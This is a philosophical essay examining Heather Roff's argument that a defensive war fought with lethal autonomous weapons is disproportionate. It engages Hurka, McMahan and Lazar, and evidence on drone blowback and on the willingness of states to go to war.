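# Heather Roff on lethal autonomous weapons and proportionality in going to war

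## The essay and the rules for going to war

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lawyers, philosophers and diplomats have mostly argued about how such weapons would behave in battle, especially whether they could spare civilians as the laws of war demand. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, Heather M. Roff (2015) asked instead whether a state may go to war at all if it plans to fight with these weapons. She concluded that it may not, even to defend itself against an unjust aggressor, because the war would fail the requirement of proportionality, roughly the rule that a war must not do more harm than its aims can justify. She reasoned that sending machines to kill while a state's own soldiers stay at home would embitter the enemy and make a negotiated peace less likely,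 and that using them would push other states into an arms race. She called these arguments conjectural, though she thought the evidence from drone warfare already supported them.

Roff, a political theorist, was then a visiting professor at the University of Denver's Josef Korbel School of International Studies and a research fellow at the US Air Force Academy's Eisenhower Center for Space and Defense Studies. The sixteen-page essay appeared in the *Case Western Reserve Journal of International Law*. It came out of a symposium on emerging military technologies that Case Western Reserve's law school held on 5 September 2014, where Roff shared a panel on autonomous weapons with Michael Newton and Gregory Noone.

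### What Roff means by an autonomous weapon

Roff's own definition is narrower than the one above. Her AWS make firing decisions on their own, can learn, and adapt how they function as their surroundings change. She took the part about learning from a 2011 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war. The ICRC has since adopted a wider definition, set out in *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021), which covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, whether or not they can learn. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that most definitions share this core, including the US Defense Department's.

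Whether AWS already exist depends on the definition. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in US Navy service since 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without an operator's input. It is an AWS in the usual sense, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats the use of AWS against missiles, radars and warships as established fact. The Phalanx hardly fits Roff's definition. In 2014, the ICRC's report of an expert meeting still treated systems that could determine their own actions, make complex decisions and adapt to their environment as a future development.

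Roff was writing about weapons that nobody yet had, but their ability to learn plays almost no part in her argument. She says the enemy grows bitter because machines do the killing while the side using them risks no soldiers. A machine with a fixed program would cause the same bitterness. If her argument works, it probably also covers some weapons outside her definition, though hardly a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

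### The six conditions

Roff works within just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight wars. The theory has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* is the set of moral and legal rules on when a state may go to war. *Jus in bello* is the set of rules on how anyone may fight a war, whoever started it. Roff lists six principles under *jus ad bellum*:

- Just cause: the state needs a reason of the right kind, above all resistance to aggression. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 supplied one.
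- Right intention: the state must actually fight for the reason it announces. Roff's example of a failure is a threatened state that wages a "defensive" war with an eye to annexing the aggressor's land.
- Proper authority: only a recognised authority may declare war. In the Middle Ages that meant princes and today it means sovereign states, so an armed group with a real grievance does not qualify.
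- Last resort: the state must first try the reasonable alternatives. Had diplomacy been able to get Iraq out of Kuwait on equally good terms, the war of 1991 would have been wrong.
- Probability of success: a small country whose army would collapse in an afternoon, with nothing gained by the fight, would be spending lives for no purpose.
- Proportionality: the war must not do excessive harm. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), cites the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. It gave NATO a just cause, yet most people think a military defence of the country would have been terribly wrong, because it risked a global nuclear war.

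In *Ethics of War Pt II*, Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012) give the same six rules and say that most accounts contain them. A war that fails to meet any one of them is wrong.

### Two tests with one name

"Proportionality" means something different in each part of the theory. Ad bellum proportionality requires that the harm caused by the war as a whole not outweigh the relevant good it will do. In bello proportionality requires that the civilian harm an attacker expects from a particular attack not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The in bello rule is also treaty law, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). As Hurka explains it, the rule allows an air force to bomb a vital munitions factory when a few civilians will unavoidably die, but forbids it to kill thousands for a trivial goal.

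The Czechoslovak case shows how the two tests can give different results. Suppose NATO had intervened and one of its pilots had destroyed a Soviet tank column on an empty road. The attack would pass the in bello test because it killed no civilians and brought a real military gain. The war would still fail the ad bellum test because it might lead to a nuclear exchange.

Theorists usually judge weapons only by the in bello rules, which govern conduct during war. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) note this in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* and cite Roff as one of the exceptions. Even Mehlman and Vallejo (2015), in *Introduction*, the foreword to the journal issue in which her essay appeared, described it as a study of proportionality and discrimination (the rule against targeting civilians) "in armed conflict", which is more or less the debate she wanted to step outside. Roff argues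 that a government deciding on war has to foresee the war's consequences, which depend partly on the weapons it means to use. Her model is nuclear weapons. Many people thought a nuclear war would clearly be disproportionate because fallout would reach neutral countries and damage the planet, and they could judge this before anyone had chosen a target.

### Which goods and harms count

Roff follows Hurka on the content of ad bellum proportionality. He treats the good and bad effects of a war differently, counting good effects only if they belong to the war's just causes. He gives the example of a country that has a just cause and is also in a recession that fighting would end, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. The recovery would be a real benefit, but Hurka does not count it because merely economic gains cannot justify killing. He also excludes the benefits of speeding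 up scientific research and pleasing soldiers who are tired of training.

Every kind of harm counts against a war, including an economic recession, but only some benefits count in its favor. Hurka describes the result as "a thumb pressed down on one side of the proportionality scale". Roff's argument depends on this asymmetry. It lets her count an arms race among third countries as a harm, while a defending state cannot offset that harm with benefits such as the commercial value of the robotics it has developed.

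But Hurka's account favors a defending state more than Roff's summary suggests. Once a state has a sufficient cause for war, such as an invasion, he lets it also count aims that could not have justified a war by themselves, such as disarming the aggressor and deterring later ones. Deterrence can count for a lot, because giving in to an invasion shows other governments that invasion works. Roff leaves these aims out and measures the defender's good by its rights alone.

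Roff also quotes Hurka's line about the thumb, but not his next sentence, which suggests that there may be a compensating thumb on the other side because relevant goods seem to count however remote they are. On this view, a nation's defence gains weight if it will keep the nation's citizens self-governing a century later. Hurka is less sure about remote harms. In his example, a country under attack from the east knows that a successful defence will prompt its western neighbour to arm, which will prompt the next country along to arm too, until those two go to war. Hurka doubts that the defender must give that war much weight, or that it could cancel the right of national defence, because many people would hold the countries that fight it responsible. He admits he cannot settle how far other people's wrongful choices lighten one's own responsibility. The arms race Roff predicts is very close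 to this example, so Hurka, whom she relies on for counting it, also gives a reason to count it for less.

### Compared with what?

Roff holds that a state considering a war should compare the war and its effects with the world as it would be without the war. She takes this comparison from the philosopher Gregory Kavka's 1991 article on whether the Gulf War was just. For example, if resisting an invasion would lead to 15,000 deaths, and the invaders would kill 10,000 of the people they conquered if left unopposed, then resistance would result in 5,000 more deaths. Counting deaths alone, the state has to ask whether its independence is worth those 5,000 lives.

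It is hard to decide what a war should be compared with. Jeff McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, credits Kavka with first noticing that a state that stays out of a war will do something else instead. Kavka proposed comparing the war with whatever the state would most probably have done. McMahan thinks one objection to this is decisive. If a government that intervenes abroad would otherwise have carried out a genocide, its intervention looks proportionate by comparison, even if it does enormous harm. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion*, accordingly argues that the baseline needs a moral qualifier.

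For a state under attack most of this difficulty disappears, since the alternative to defence is submission. But how much Roff has to prove then depends on the choice of baseline. McMahan judges necessity by comparing an act of defence with other means of achieving the same defence, and proportionality by comparing it with doing nothing to stop the threatened harm. If a war fought by AWS would merely do more harm than the same war fought by soldiers, it fails the test of necessity, and the remedy is to send soldiers. It is disproportionate in McMahan's sense only if its harms are excessive even when the alternative is surrender. Hurka allows a broader version of proportionality that also considers other ways of achieving the just cause. Roff could appeal to it, but it would support only the weaker conclusion that a state should defend itself by other means.

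Roff writes that proportionality is tied to all the other ad bellum principles, so that if a war fails it, the rest will fall "like a line of dominos". She attributes this connection to Hurka, but he holds only that proportionality can absorb two of the other conditions, probability of success and last resort. A hopeless war does harm for no benefit, and a war that diplomacy could have replaced does extra harm for no extra benefit. Just cause, right intention and proper authority stay separate. Hurka's Czechoslovak example counts against Roff's claim, because in it NATO keeps its just cause although the war would be disproportionate. The difference matters little, because a war that fails on proportionality is already wrong.

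### Proportionality in the law of self-defence

International lawyers use "proportionality" for a different test. The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Customary law requires that the defence be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers commonly take "proportionate" to mean that the defender may use only the force needed to halt and repel the attack.

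McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, traces how the legal idea of proportionality developed. It is usually traced to the *Caroline* incident of 1837, a British raid that led to an exchange of letters between the American statesman Daniel Webster and the British envoy Lord Ashburton. McMahan points out that the passages lawyers cite on proportionality are mostly about necessity. Ashburton, for example, defended the raid by saying that the British had chosen the hour of night when the fewest people were likely to be killed. Roberto Ago, a rapporteur for the UN's International Law Commission, gave a clearer statement in 1980. He wrote that a defender may have to use more force than it suffered, and that what matters is the result the defence is meant to achieve. In 2005 the International Court of Justice considered Uganda's claim that it had acted in self-defence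 in the Congo. The court found that seizing airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from the border "would not seem proportionate" to the cross-border raids Uganda complained of. The court judged the response against the attacks, while Ago judged it against its defensive purpose, so the legal test is not perfectly uniform. Both approaches still focus on the attack and the response to it.

Roff uses the moral test. She cites the Charter and some American criminal law, but her argument depends on Hurka's rule that foreseeable harms of every kind count, including harms to countries that have no part in the war. Suppose a state drives out an invader with AWS, stops at its own border and kills few civilians. On the common legal reading, its defence is proportionate even if the victory sets off an arms race on another continent, whereas Roff would count the arms race among the harms.

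Law and morality also differ over when a state may begin to fight. In Roff's example, the aggressor has only issued a threat so far. She notes that the law requires an armed attack before a state may respond, whereas morality may permit a response to an imminent attack. If Roff is right, some defensive wars would therefore be wrong but not illegal. McMahan would like the law to be able to condemn disproportionate wars, especially those likely to escalate to nuclear weapons, even when they are necessary for a just cause. He regards Ago's remark and the 2005 judgment as hopeful signs.

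## The argument that a war fought by machines is disproportionate

Roff tests her claim on the easiest case for a defender. State A, an unjust aggressor, threatens the territory or sovereignty of State D, and State D is able to answer with AWS. She stipulates that State D would send only machines, so that nobody can justify the war by pointing to its soldiers' right to protect their own lives. Her essay does not number its steps, but the argument comes to roughly this:

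1. A state may go to war only if the harm the war will foreseeably cause, of every kind, does not outweigh the relevant good it will do.
2. The weapons a state plans to use affect how much good and harm the war will do.
3. If only machines face the invader, no soldier of State D is in imminent danger, so State D has only its rights as a state to set against the harm.
4. State D must count the later rounds of the war as well as the first, including a round in which the AWS have failed and soldiers have to fight.
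5. Using AWS will make the enemy more hostile and a settlement less likely, and it will start an arms race.
6. These harms, added to the ordinary harms of fighting, outweigh the good of protecting State D's rights.
7. So State D may not go to war if it plans to fight with AWS.

Roff makes two claims here that need different support. The distortion claim is that AWS make a war look less harmful than it is. She argues that a government that expects to fight without losing anyone will forget what comes after the first round, and that this "artificially manipulates one's sense of ad bellum proportionality". The violation claim is that the war is disproportionate once the government has counted everything. The distortion claim does not establish the violation claim, because a government that has left out some harms may add them in and find that the war is still proportionate. The violation claim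 needs premises 5 and 6. Roff gives evidence for premise 5, but for premise 6 she does not compare the size of the harms with the size of the good.

### Who is in danger when machines fight

Most theories of self-defence allow killing only to stop an imminent harm to someone's vital interests. An ordinary invasion endangers the state, its soldiers and its people all at once, so lawyers seldom have to ask which of these dangers justifies the killing. Roff thinks they must ask when a state defends itself with AWS. In Scenario One, State D must either answer State A's threat with AWS or capitulate. If it fights, none of its soldiers faces the invader, so the first harm is damage to machines, which are property. Common law does not let people kill to protect property. Roff cites cases including *Katko v. Briney* (1971), in which an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who broke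 into their empty farmhouse. The court said that human safety matters more in law than property, and that deadly force is lawful only if the intruder also threatens someone's safety.

That exception weakens the analogy. An invading army usually does threaten someone's safety, even if it meets machines first. A city wall also takes the first blow of a siege, but the people behind it are still defending their lives as well as the wall. Roff partly concedes this when she writes that a robotic army "mitigates" the imminence of the harm to the people, which means that it reduces the imminence without removing it.

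Roff also considers the objection that the threat to the state justifies killing in defence, whatever the means, and that State D has simply found a weapon that spares its soldiers. She replies that State D must then justify all the harm of the war by its rights alone, and must reasonably expect to secure them. Anyone who thinks those rights would also justify sending soldiers must allow for the possibility that the AWS will fail and soldiers will take over. By this point the reply no longer relies on imminence and depends on premise 4.

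Donovan Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, thinks the appeal to imminence shows only that territorial integrity is the main good for State D to weigh against the harms of war. This seems right, because Premise 3 leaves open whether that good outweighs the harms. The premise also applies only to a war without soldiers. Once State D sends people to fight beside the machines, as Roff expects of any real war in the near term, some of its soldiers are in danger again.

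Premise 3 would support the argument more strongly if a state's rights alone were not enough to justify killing. Philosophers debate this using the case of a "bloodless invasion", in which the invader wants political control and will hurt nobody who submits. David Rodin, summarising his book *War and Self-Defense* for the Carnegie Council, observes that just war theory lets a state resist even then, but he can find no value in a state's independence that would justify the killing. He rejects order because a conqueror can supply it too, and a nation's particular way of life because some ways of life are cruel.

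Seth Lazar argues in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression* that ordinary morality lets a person kill people who are not culpable only to protect vital interests, such as the interest in not being killed or tortured. Living under one's own state's control is not a vital interest in this sense. If Scotland seceded, the English would lose political control of Scotland but suffer nothing like being kidnapped. Any real war kills people who are not culpable, so ordinary morality forbids going to war to resist a purely political invasion. Lazar treats this result as a reason to doubt that the ethics of war reduces to the ethics of individual self-defence. Rodin instead accepts the result and gives up the usual view of national defence.

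There are several ways to resist the conclusion. Discussing Ukraine in *Against the Odds*, Lang (2024) points out that a victim has little reason to trust an invader who has just threatened to slaughter it, and that it will find resistance harder after surrendering. He also describes a mugger who threatens to kill his victim over £50. The victim may not kill to keep the £50 but may shove the mugger. If the mugger responds with deadly force, the victim is then defending a life. Bazargan-Forward argues that political subjugation is itself a grave form of disrespect, built into institutions, and permits far more defensive violence than the theft of a wallet does.

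Most of this dispute applies equally to wars fought by soldiers. If State D's independence is not worth killing for, State D may not send soldiers either. The mugger argument is the exception. Soldiers who resist an invasion may kill to save themselves because the invader's violence puts their lives at risk, but if a machine resists, the invader's first violent response falls on the machine. AWS therefore remove one justification for fighting a bloodless invader, which is probably the best case for premise 3. Using AWS does not affect Lang's reason for distrusting the invader, since occupation would leave the same civilians exposed whether people or machines had defended them.

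### Counting every round

Scenario Two adds a second round. State D sends AWS at time T1. If they prove insufficient, it must decide at T2 whether to capitulate or to send soldiers with conventional weapons. The enemy will have changed by then, so State D cannot carry its first estimate forward. Roff compares it to a commander who expects that an attack on the enemy's right flank will drive the enemy back, and who therefore places troops in the rear position beforehand. She puts the test into a formula:

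P = Σ (b(Tᵢ) − h(Tᵢ)), with the condition P ≥ 0

Here b(Tᵢ) is the relevant benefit in a given round and h(Tᵢ) is the harm. State D subtracts harm from benefit in each round and adds up the results (Σ). What happens in later rounds depends on the response State D chose at the start. The war is proportionate if the total, P, is zero or more. Hurka asks for slightly more in *Proportionality and Necessity*, where he requires the net effect of a war to be "sufficiently positive".

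Roff gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the formula works. Capitulation is worth zero, and protecting State D's rights is worth 100.

| Course of the war | Benefit | Harm | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round forecast: AWS win, no wider effects | 100 | 30 | +70 |
| AWS win at once, arms race counted | 100 | 30 + 20 = 50 | +50 |
| AWS fail at T1, soldiers win at T2 | 0 + 100 | 50 + 60 = 110 | −10 |
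| Soldiers fight from the start | 100 | 80 | +20 |

The table supports the distortion claim, because a government that looks only at the first round expects +70 but may get −10. The violation claim is true in the third row and false in the second, so a government deciding on war has to estimate how likely each outcome is. If the AWS have a chance p of winning at once, the expected value of the plan is 50p − 10(1 − p), or 60p − 10. The plan passes Roff's test once p reaches one in six, and it does better than sending soldiers, which scores +20, once p passes one half. Between those two values the war is proportionate but fails the test of necessity, because soldiers would achieve the same good with less harm.

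Roff's formula contains no probabilities, but they are easy to add. Lazar includes them from the start in *Moral Sunk Costs*, where an act is disproportionate if its expected moral costs outweigh its expected moral benefits. But adding them makes a categorical conclusion harder to defend. With these numbers, a state whose AWS were certain to win at once would fail the test only if the harm from the arms race exceeded 70. If that harm were 10 or less, the war would pass even if the AWS were certain to fail. Premise 6 has to hold for every state that might defend itself with AWS, and Roff doesn't estimate the harm or the odds.

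Roff's argument also has to hold whatever the aggressor intends. In a footnote, Roff says that State A's threat might be anything from installing a new regime to genocide. If stopping a genocide is worth 500 on the same scale, the worst row of the table comes to +390, and the arms race would have to be vastly more destructive to make the war disproportionate. The formula supports only the conclusion that a war with AWS is wrong when its later harms are large and the AWS are unlikely to settle it quickly, but Roff concludes that even the clearest defensive war would be wrong.

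Her formula also leaves open whose deaths belong in h. She says that State D must count all foreseen harms, but many theorists would leave out the deaths of State A's soldiers. Rodin holds that an innocent person may kill any number of culpable attackers, since proportionality in self-defence compares the harm to each attacker with the harm that attacker threatens. McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, separates "narrow" proportionality, which governs harm to people whose wrongdoing has made them liable to it, from "wide" proportionality, which governs harm to everyone else. State D's soldiers count towards wide proportionality because they fight for a just cause and have done nothing to lose their rights, and including them favours the use of machines. Leaving out the attackers would reduce the harm of fighting in every row.

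### What State D should do if the machines fail

Suppose State D has sent its AWS and they have failed. Other states have begun to arm, so 50 units of harm have already happened or can no longer be prevented. Sending soldiers now would bring 100 units of benefit and 60 more units of harm. This gives a net benefit of 40 if the first 50 units of harm are left out, but a net harm of 10 if they are included, so whether State D may continue depends on whether they count.

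McMahan thinks deaths already caused do not count in deciding whether continuing a war is proportionate. He imagines a just cause worth the deaths of 1,000 innocent civilians. The war has killed that many without success, and winning it would kill 500 more. On what he calls the Quota View, the state has reached its limit and must stop. On the Prospective View, which he defends, the state should consider only whether victory is worth another 500 deaths. He compares the state to a bystander who pulls a switch to turn a runaway trolley away from five people. The switch malfunctions, and two other people are killed. She repairs it and can still save the five by turning the trolley towards one other person. McMahan thinks she may pull the switch again, even if killing three to save five would have been too many at the outset. A second bystander who arrived at that moment could surely do so, and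 he sees no reason why the first should be more restricted.

Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, replies that the trolley case proves nothing, because someone who counts the earlier deaths will describe the choice differently and reach a different answer. He also objects that the Prospective View sets no limit on killing. If each new round of fighting looks worthwhile on its own, the total killed can grow forever in pursuit of a limited good. On this view, critics who condemned the long war in Afghanistan for its cumulative harm misunderstood proportionality, which he finds hard to believe. McMahan answers that a government whose forecasts keep failing should stop trusting them, and would soon have to give up the war for that reason.

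Lazar proposes a compromise in which the reasons for pursuing the goal lose weight as the harm accumulates, though never below a certain minimum. A state could then always accept a tiny further harm for a great good, but it could not keep running the same grave risk indefinitely. Uzan (2020), following the philosopher Victor Tadros, counts four camps in the debate. Moellendorf has since developed his own position in *Two Conceptions of the Proportionality Budget for Jus Ex Bello* (2023), arguing for a limit that one could justify to the people who might suffer and die in the war. He thinks this limit would restrict both starting a war and continuing one.

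Roff's formula, applied at T2, gives the same answer as the Quota View, because it adds the losses of the first round to those of the second. But she intends governments to use it before a war, when all the harm still lies ahead and both camps would count it. The dispute still matters then, because State D has to predict what it will do if the machines fail. If it may rightly send soldiers, failure has a value of −10 and the plan passes once p reaches 1/6, as before. If past harm will oblige it to surrender, failure has a value of −50, because the harm of the first round will have achieved nothing. The expected value becomes 100p − 50 and the plan passes only once p reaches 1/2, so a strict view of past harm strengthens Roff's argument.

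Roff could find stronger support in McMahan, who suggests that if a state's chance of winning within the limits of proportionality is more than marginally below 100 per cent, the war seems disproportionate and the state should not begin it. State D would then need to be nearly sure of its machines, and Roff could argue that no state can be. But hardly any government is nearly sure of winning an ordinary war within such limits either, so the standard would also rule out a great many defensive wars fought by soldiers, which Roff does not want.

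### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Roff's comparison with nuclear weapons supports premise 2, because fallout on neutral countries could make an otherwise just war wrong. But fallout harms those countries by a physical process, whatever anyone decides afterwards, while the harms Roff expects from AWS depend on an enemy refusing to negotiate and on governments choosing to arm. Such harms are harder to predict, and, as Hurka suggests, a defender may not be fully responsible for them. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that AWS also make a war disproportionate.

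She also discusses the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. In her summary, the court found that possessing nuclear weapons or threatening to use them was not illegal, and that any use must satisfy humanitarian law (the rules on conduct in war) and environmental principles. Her summary makes the opinion sound more permissive than it was. The court found no comprehensive ban in treaty or custom, but it also held that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. It said it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

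In the part of the opinion closest to Roff's question, on self-defence, the court said that proportionality may not by itself rule out nuclear weapons in all circumstances. The court applied the legal test, which is narrower than Roff's, so she could disagree without inconsistency. She also says there is wide agreement that nuclear weapons are disproportionate, whatever the court held. Even so, the court would not say that the most destructive weapon in existence makes every defensive war disproportionate, whereas Roff draws that conclusion about autonomous weapons, which might do far less damage.

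### Soldiers' lives

Roff says the obvious objection to her view is that it seems morally perverse. If a state can defend itself without losing anyone, the objection goes, it is strange to say that it is morally required to send people to be shot at. In a note, she cites Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two law professors who argued against a ban on AWS in 2013. The philosopher Bradley Strawser had made a similar point about remotely piloted drones in 2010, arguing that, other things being equal, a commander should not order anyone to take a potentially lethal risk unless it helps to achieve something that safer means could not.

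Roff answers that the objection covers only one round. Using machines may spare soldiers at first but cause more deaths later, by prolonging the war or spreading the weapons to other states. The duty to protect one's people, she writes, "may sometimes require placing some of those people in harm's way". In Strawser's terms, she denies that other things are equal, but she does not claim that there is anything good about soldiers dying.

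This reply is coherent, but it depends entirely on premise 6, and "sometimes" is weaker than her claim elsewhere that a threatened state must, it seems, be willing to sacrifice its people's lives "as a first step" before any response can count as proportionate. The numbers above do not support that claim. If the AWS had a nine in ten chance of winning at once, using them would have an expected value of +44, against +20 for sending soldiers, so State D would be ordering people to their deaths for a worse expected result.

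Some of the harm she wants to avoid would also fall on other countries, so State D's soldiers would be dying partly to spare foreigners an arms race. McMahan's account makes it harder to justify ordering them to do so. He thinks soldiers may volunteer to give their lives for others, at least up to a point, but that a death toll acceptable among volunteers can be too high for a government to impose by command.

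## The predicted harms: lasting hostility, an arms race and more wars

Roff's conclusion depends on how enemies and other governments will react to AWS. Much of her evidence came from US drone strikes. Researchers have since studied those strikes much more closely, and others have tested whether uncrewed weapons make people more willing to fight.

### Lasting hostility

Roff borrows Albert Camus's idea that when people kill through machines, what is "gained in cleanliness is lost in understanding". She thinks an enemy that faces only machines will conclude that the other side does not consider enemy lives worth the risk of sending a soldier. This breeds hatred, and people who hate each other stop seeking peace terms, so the war goes on until one side collapses or surrenders. A longer war does more harm, and State D will find it harder to predict whether it can win.

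Her main source on this hatred is *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University. She thinks the evidence suggests that US strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia increased animosity and helped terrorist groups recruit. She expects AWS to cause even more resentment because they might need nobody in the region, whereas drones still need crews at nearby airstrips.

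Roff cites figures on how wars end to show that hatred prevents peace. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67, or about 64 per cent, ended in a negotiated settlement. About two-thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction. Roff says in a footnote that the hatred AWS provoke would make a war between states follow the civil-war pattern. She gives no argument for this claim, but if it is right, the chance of a settlement would fall from roughly two in three to one in three.

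Her footnote suggests a reason to doubt it. She notes that civil wars typically involve an indivisible good as well as deep distrust. Two factions cannot both run the same government, but State A and State D might be fighting over land, which they could divide whether soldiers or machines did the fighting. We cannot tell from her figures how much of the effect comes from hatred and how much from indivisible stakes, or whether hatred prolonged these wars or long wars produced the hatred.

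The evidence on drones has improved since 2015 but is divided. Shah (2018), in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback*, found little or no sign that strikes had increased militant recruitment in Pakistan. He attributed recruitment to political and economic grievances, repression by the Pakistani state and coercion by militant groups. He drew on interviews with people from North Waziristan, the district where strikes were most frequent. Asked whether strikes created new militants, 71 per cent of them said no and 8 per cent said yes.

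Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, counts 167 interviews and points out that they were a convenience sample of displaced people. Many were elders, lawyers or officials, whom the Taliban tended to target and who therefore had reason to welcome the strikes. In four other polls of Pakistan's tribal areas from 2010 to 2017, 59 to 76 per cent opposed the strikes. The results may differ partly because different people were asked. The Monkey Cage's *Does U.S. drone warfare in countries like Pakistan really cause blowback* (2018) reports that people directly exposed to strikes and people who only hear about them hold widely different beliefs about the facts. Those who only hear about strikes probably matter more to Roff's argument, since most of an enemy's public will be far from the front.

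Interviews cannot establish whether drone strikes cause terrorist attacks. Comparing dates cannot either, because the CIA may strike when it expects an attack. Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, used the weather instead. Drones fly less on gusty days, and wind should not otherwise affect terrorists' plans, so if attacks rise after calm days, the strikes are probably responsible. They studied 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016 and attributed up to 19 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan to them. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced these results. But when they allowed for differences between years, the link between wind and strikes, on which the method depends, became much weaker.

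In *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, Saeed and Spagat used cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base instead. They estimate that each strike caused, on average, at least one suicide bombing within a month, and that 27 to 33 per cent of suicide bombings from July 2008 to the end of 2016 were reactions to strikes. By contrast, in *The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, Johnston and Sarbahi (2016) found some evidence that strikes helped counterterrorism, but they looked only at areas near the strikes, while Saeed and Spagat counted bombings across the country. Both findings could be true if strikes disrupted militants locally and provoked others elsewhere.

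Even if the strikes did provoke attacks, that would not be enough to support Roff's claim that people resent being killed by machines more than being killed by soldiers, because these studies compare strikes with no strikes. Mahmood and Jetter point out in their earlier working paper, *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (2019), that Pakistan allowed no American ground troops or other air strikes. This makes the effect of drones easier to isolate but leaves no strikes by piloted aircraft for comparison. Saeed and Spagat also found that the largest reactions followed strikes that killed militant leaders, which looks more like revenge for those deaths than anger at the lack of a pilot.

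Roff could say that she doesn't need the comparison with soldiers, because proportionality compares the war with surrender, so all the hostility the war causes counts. But then the hostility that soldiers cause would count too, and her argument would no longer be specifically about AWS.

There is also some evidence that hostility fades. Butt reports that the share of Pakistanis with an unfavourable view of the United States rose from 68 per cent in 2010 to 80 per cent in 2012, then fell to 59 per cent in 2014, after President Obama sharply cut the number of strikes. Butt warns that this is only a correlation. Still, if hostility can fall that much in two years, it need not prevent a settlement for long.

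Phillips replies to Roff that every imbalance in war causes resentment, whether in numbers, position, tactics or technology. Most modern wars already pit a state against a much weaker armed group, so adding AWS might not make the weaker side much angrier. This is plausible, though it remains unclear how much anger AWS would add. He also says that justice does not require a state to appease the wrongdoer straight away, but this mostly misses Roff's argument. She counts the enemy's anger because it prolongs the killing, and some of the people killed will be innocent. Phillips would do better to use Hurka's doubts about counting other people's wrongful choices, since State A is refusing to end an unjust war.

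### An arms race

Roff also expects that once one country uses AWS, others will come to see them as necessary. Because she includes every foreseen harm, she counts the resulting arms race against State D even if State D doesn't want one and takes no part in it.

But State D should count only the arming that its own war causes, and the quotation at the head of Roff's essay suggests that other states would do much of the arming anyway. In May 2014 Dmitry Rogozin, then Russia's deputy prime minister, said that Russia needed "war robots" so that "our boys do not die". Roff then quotes a Pentagon report on how much American forces value unmanned systems. So two of the largest military powers wanted such machines, or something close to them, before any state had used AWS in the way she imagines. In the worked example above, the arms race added 20 units of harm. If other states would have done three-quarters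 of the arming anyway, State D should count only 5 of them.

The war in Ukraine shows how hard it is to tell why states automate their weapons. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both adopted drones that can finish an attack on a chosen target after jamming cuts the link to the operator. An operator still picks the target, so these drones are not fully AWS, but they are a step towards them. Roff's prediction that states will copy each other could explain why both sides adopted them, but a simpler explanation is that both needed drones that could withstand jamming. An invaded country that automates its drones for that reason may have little influence on whether its enemy and other armies do the same, since they might have done so anyway.

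Roff's argument therefore applies most strongly to the first state to use AWS and weakens with each state that follows. The combined harm could be enormous even if no single state adds enough to make its own war disproportionate. That would be a good reason for states to agree on limits, but it would not show that a particular defender acts wrongly.

Most of the harm in an arms race has to come from the use of the weapons, since weapons in storage cost money but kill nobody. Some could come from accidents. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that competition pushes developers of AI in general to deploy systems before testing them properly, which would be especially dangerous with weapons. Roff stresses war. She writes that autonomous war becomes more likely "as it becomes easier to execute", so her argument about the arms race depends on her next prediction, that there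 will be more wars.

### More wars

According to the threshold argument, weapons that spare a state's own soldiers make it readier to go to war. Blanchard and Taddeo trace the argument to two papers from 2008. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, wrote that the bodies of soldiers coming home are one of the greatest inhibitors of military action, so a government that expects fewer deaths among its soldiers has less reason to hold back. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, was most worried about democracies, where leaders must persuade the public that a war is worth the lives lost. He feared that robots would make it easier to lead "an unwilling nation into war".

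This prediction is about the number of wars, whereas Roff's conclusion is about whether a particular war is permissible. The threshold argument could be true even if every defensive war fought with AWS were proportionate, because the extra wars might all be acts of aggression. A lower threshold could also do some good. A small country that would have surrendered to an invader might resist if it could do so without losing its soldiers, and that prospect might deter the invader. Roff's distortion claim comes closest to the threshold argument, since in both, a government underestimates the harm of a war it expects to fight without casualties. In her violation claim, extra wars are one more harm caused by the arms race.

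Most of the evidence on readiness to fight concerns remotely piloted drones. They are a reasonable stand-in for AWS on this question, because the threshold argument depends on soldiers not being at risk, and that is true whether a distant pilot or a program chooses the target. They are less useful as evidence about unintended attacks, since a pilot can hold fire when something looks wrong.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, asked Americans about hypothetical military operations. Whatever the purpose of the operation, support was highest for drone strikes, lower for attacks by piloted aircraft and lowest for ground troops. The type of force affected support about as much as the chance of success or the likelihood of civilian deaths did. Walsh and Schulzke think this effect could tip a closely divided public but is probably too small to cause many more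 wars. They also found that people who believed a weapon was accurate were more upset when it killed civilians, which works against the effect.

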